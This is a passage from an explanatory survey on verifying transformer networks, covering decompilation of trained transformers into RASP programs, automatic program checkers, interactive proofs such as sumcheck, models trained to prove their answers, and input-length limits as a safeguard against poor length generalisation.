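| Fixed precision, any positional encodings | decidable, but at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

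These are worst-case results about methods that must give a correct answer for every network of a given type. They don't rule out methods that sometimes give up, or proofs about particular networks. Software can already verify some properties of simpler networks that take inputs of a fixed size, and researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, these tools still largely cannot handle transformers.

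Verification also requires a precise statement of what the network should do. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that someone who could define exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Narrower properties are easier to define, such as that a small change to a picture should not change the answer.

### Recovering a program from a trained network

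A short program is much easier to reason about than millions of weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting such a program from a trained transformer. The program is written in D-RASP, a language whose operations correspond closely to the parts of a transformer. A D-RASP program can compare positions, average information from the positions it selects, and apply a function at each position separately.

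The first step rewrites the whole network in this language. Each route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable, so the program refers to tokens and positions instead of uninterpretable lists of numbers. The translation is exact if multiplication by constants can replace the network's layer normalisation. But the program is enormous, at 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string.

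The second step removes every line that makes little difference to the answers. It also tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "select the previous position". This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which calculate each symbol's share of the string and choose the largest. A one-layer network for the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

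The extracted program for copying strings without repeated symbols also makes sense. It labels every position with the symbol just before it. After writing *a*, it finds the position labelled *a* and writes the symbol there. If *a* occurred twice with different successors, this rule would not determine which one to write, and larger language models make copying errors in the same circumstances.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They attempted extraction on networks that had generalised to the longer inputs and on some that had not:

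| Tasks | Programs extracted when the network generalised | Programs extracted when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence that small transformers that generalise often do so by following a simple rule. A failed extraction, however, is only weak evidence that a network will fail on longer inputs, because extraction failed on five formal languages even though the networks generalised. For brackets nested to a limited depth, it succeeded for limits of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for 3, where the layer normalisation could not be simplified.

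### Does the program equal the network?

The program for brackets nested at most four deep shows what a proof can add. At each position it calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share provides a unit for measuring the others. In effect, the program applies three rules:

- An opening bracket may come next if the number of unclosed brackets is below four.
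- A closing bracket may come next if that number is above zero.
- The string may end if that number is zero.

A proof by induction covers strings of every length. Each string starts with zero unclosed brackets. If the number of unclosed brackets is between zero and four at one position, the first two rules keep it in that range at the next. Every string that follows the rules therefore stays within the limit, and the third rule ensures that all its brackets match. The rules also permit every correctly matched string within the limit, since such a string never contains a forbidden bracket.

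Software can often find proofs like this. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built the first automatic checker for C-RASP, the counting language. The checker turns each count into a running total in Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes the result to Kind 2, an existing verification tool. It can prove that two programs agree on all inputs, or that one never accepts a string that the other rejects. It can't succeed on every pair, because the equivalence problem is undecidable. On each benchmark, though, learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

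These conclusions are about the program. Applying them to the network requires showing that the two agree at every length, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues check this only by testing. They count an extraction as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions throughout at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. We therefore still have to ask whether the network matches the extracted program beyond the tested lengths, just as we originally had to ask whether it matches parity or some other language there.

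This matters because of the pruning step. A component that became active only at position 1,000 would have no effect on inputs of 150 symbols, so the method would remove it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also tried extracting programs using only the training lengths. They succeeded for some networks that had failed to generalise, but the extracted programs did not necessarily match those networks on longer inputs.

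Rounding and small errors can also make the two differ. The second line of the bracket program is a function that the network learned, and the three rules are an interpretation of how that function behaves on sample inputs. An extra bracket changes the shares less as the string grows, so an error in the learned function that doesn't change the answer at length 150 could reverse it at length one million. These networks also have learned position vectors only up to a fixed maximum, so their behaviour beyond it is undefined, while a program that doesn't use positions can run at any length.

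One solution is to use the extracted program in place of the network. The proof then applies to the software that people run, and it no longer matters whether the network matches the program. This is practical for brackets, but a programmer could have written that program without training a network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, which also has to store grammar and facts about the world. They suggest that such models may contain small programs for particular tasks, but their experiments do not test this.

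The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has the less demanding goal of estimating from a network's weights how often it will produce some harmful output, even one too rare to appear in random tests. In 2024 its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this for outputs of small language models with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching for inputs likely to trigger the output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the network's internal values, and both worked better than plain random sampling. Such an estimate depends on the distribution of inputs, so it covers longer inputs only if the distribution includes them.

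The center uses the word "advice" differently from complexity theory. In a conjecture that its researcher Eric Neyman published in 2025, a verifier receives a circuit and an advice string that helps it confirm that the circuit has some unusual property. The string can differ even between circuits of the same size, so it resembles a certificate in NP more than the advice in P/poly.

### Checking an answer without trusting the network

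For some tasks, a checker can detect a wrong answer without knowing how the network produced it. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea in the late 1980s as program checking. A checker receives a program and an input, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer. If the answer to the given input is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability. An accepted answer doesn't show that the program will be right next time.

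*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) builds on their work and on earlier randomised methods by Rūsiņš Freivalds. His test for matrix multiplication is a simple example. Suppose a network claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*. The checker chooses a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s, and compares

$$A(Br) \quad \text{with} \quad Cr$$

If *C* is wrong, then $AB - C$ has a non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. Changing the *j*-th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row *i*, so the results can't be equal in both cases. A wrong product therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent checks with probability less than one in a million. For *n* = 1,000, the 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the usual method takes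 a billion.

The proof holds for every *n* and makes no assumption about where *C* came from. Even if the network switched rules at *n* = 51 or filled in the matrix at random, a wrong product will fail the checks just as reliably.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Some answers are hard to check by themselves but easy to check with additional information. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it rejects wrong answers with high probability, whatever the input and whatever the model does. The model's success rate is only an average, measured on inputs from a particular distribution.

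They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For numbers *a* and *b*, the model outputs a proposed divisor *y* and two whole numbers *u* and *v*. The verifier checks that *y* divides both *a* and *b*, and that

$$ua + vb = y$$

Any number that divides both *a* and *b* also divides the left-hand side, so it divides *y* and can't be larger than *y*. For 30 and 42, the model could answer 6 and give 3 and −2 as proof, since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. If it answered 3, no proof would work, because every possible left-hand side is a multiple of 6. The same argument holds for numbers of any length.

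The model was a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. On 1,000 new pairs, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

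Learning to prove an answer was much harder than learning to give one. If the model was trained without intermediate steps, the verifier would reject more than a third of its correct answers. Training with rewards helped, but it took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training with intermediate steps.

Amit and colleagues did not report results on longer numbers, and the evidence in the last three sections gives no reason to expect the model to do well on them. But if it did badly, the verifier would reject its answers, so a user would get no answer instead of a wrong one. Poor length generalisation would therefore make the system less useful without weakening the guarantee against wrong answers, which comes from the verifier. The same applies to language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

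### Which tasks have a short verifier

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less work than finding the answer. Parity is a poor candidate because a verifier can compute it directly. Satisfiability is a better one because a setting of the variables that makes the formula true is easy to check. But an unsatisfiable formula has no such setting, so proving a no answer requires another method.

An interactive proof lets the verifier ask questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every language in PSPACE has an interactive proof (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). PSPACE is the class of languages that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, including the set of unsatisfiable formulas.

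The sumcheck protocol can verify a sum of $2^n$ terms in *n* rounds. Suppose the model outputs a total for the sum of a polynomial $p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ over all settings of its variables to 0 or 1. It first sends a polynomial $g(x_1)$, which should be the sum of *p* over all the variables except $x_1$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1)$ equals the total and chooses a random number $r_1$. The next round checks the value $g(r_1)$ in the same way. After *n* rounds, the verifier only has to calculate *p* at one random point.

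If the original claim is false, the model must send a false polynomial in the first round, and it can escape only if a random choice happens to fall where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree in at most *d* places. With numbers from a finite system of *q* elements, the probability of being deceived is therefore at most

$$\frac{nd}{q}$$

For 100 variables, degree 10 and *q* around $2^{128}$, this is less than one in $10^{35}$, even though the sum has more than $10^{30}$ terms. A mistake in the protocol or its proof would undermine the guarantee, so *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

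Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computation, which no trained model has. Amit and colleagues point to a smaller class of problems for which an honest prover can run in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. These are the problems solvable by log-space-uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth at most a power of $\log n$. Uniformity helps because the verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit, but it can work out the few facts it needs from a short program that describes the wiring at every length. An arbitrary non-uniform family comes with no such program.

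In all these cases, someone must first define a correct answer precisely enough for a short program to check. No one can do this for a summary of a long document or a reply to a person in distress. A second language model used as the judge does not provide the same guarantee, because it may also fail on long inputs. Amit and colleagues also note that their current method trains a separate model for each task, although in principle one model could learn to satisfy many verifiers.

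### Refusing longer inputs

When there is no proof or verifier, a developer can refuse inputs longer than those tested. Software can count tokens reliably, so a network that switches to a wrong rule at length 51 does no harm if it never receives more than 50 symbols. The limit must cover everything the network reads, including earlier conversation, documents from tools and its own intermediate text. Otherwise, even a short question could result in a total input longer than any tested.

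Limiting input length doesn't prove that the network is right on the inputs it still accepts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that, for a wide range of transformers, finding a bad input of at most *n* symbols is NP-complete when difficulty is measured against *n* itself. The problem is NEXPTIME-complete when difficulty is measured against the number of digits in *n*, which is only seven for a limit of one million. In practice, the developer would rely on random tests, which bound the failure rate only for inputs like those tested.

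The main drawback of a length limit is that it excludes longer inputs, which are often the ones people most want help with. Mythos 5, for example, scored above 90 on GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens but not at one million. A developer who required a score above 90 and had only these two results would have to set the limit at 256,000 tokens, giving up about three quarters of the window. Raising the limit requires more long tests, which take a lot of computation. Running 3,000 tests of a million tokens each means processing three billion tokens, and in ordinary attention the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length.

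For some tasks, a developer can keep the limit and still accept long inputs. To find the parity of a million bits, an ordinary program could divide them into 50,000 blocks of 20, use a network to compute the parity of each block, and combine the answers. There are only 1,048,576 possible blocks, so the developer could test them all. As with Llama 4's queue system, the tests would then cover inputs of every length, provided that the network is deterministic. If the last block can be shorter, testing all possible shorter blocks takes only about as many tests again. This method works because the correct answer for the whole string depends only on the answers for its parts. It can fail for a contract, because a clause on page 3 may conflict with one on page 900, and a network that processes ten pages at a time may never process the two clauses together.
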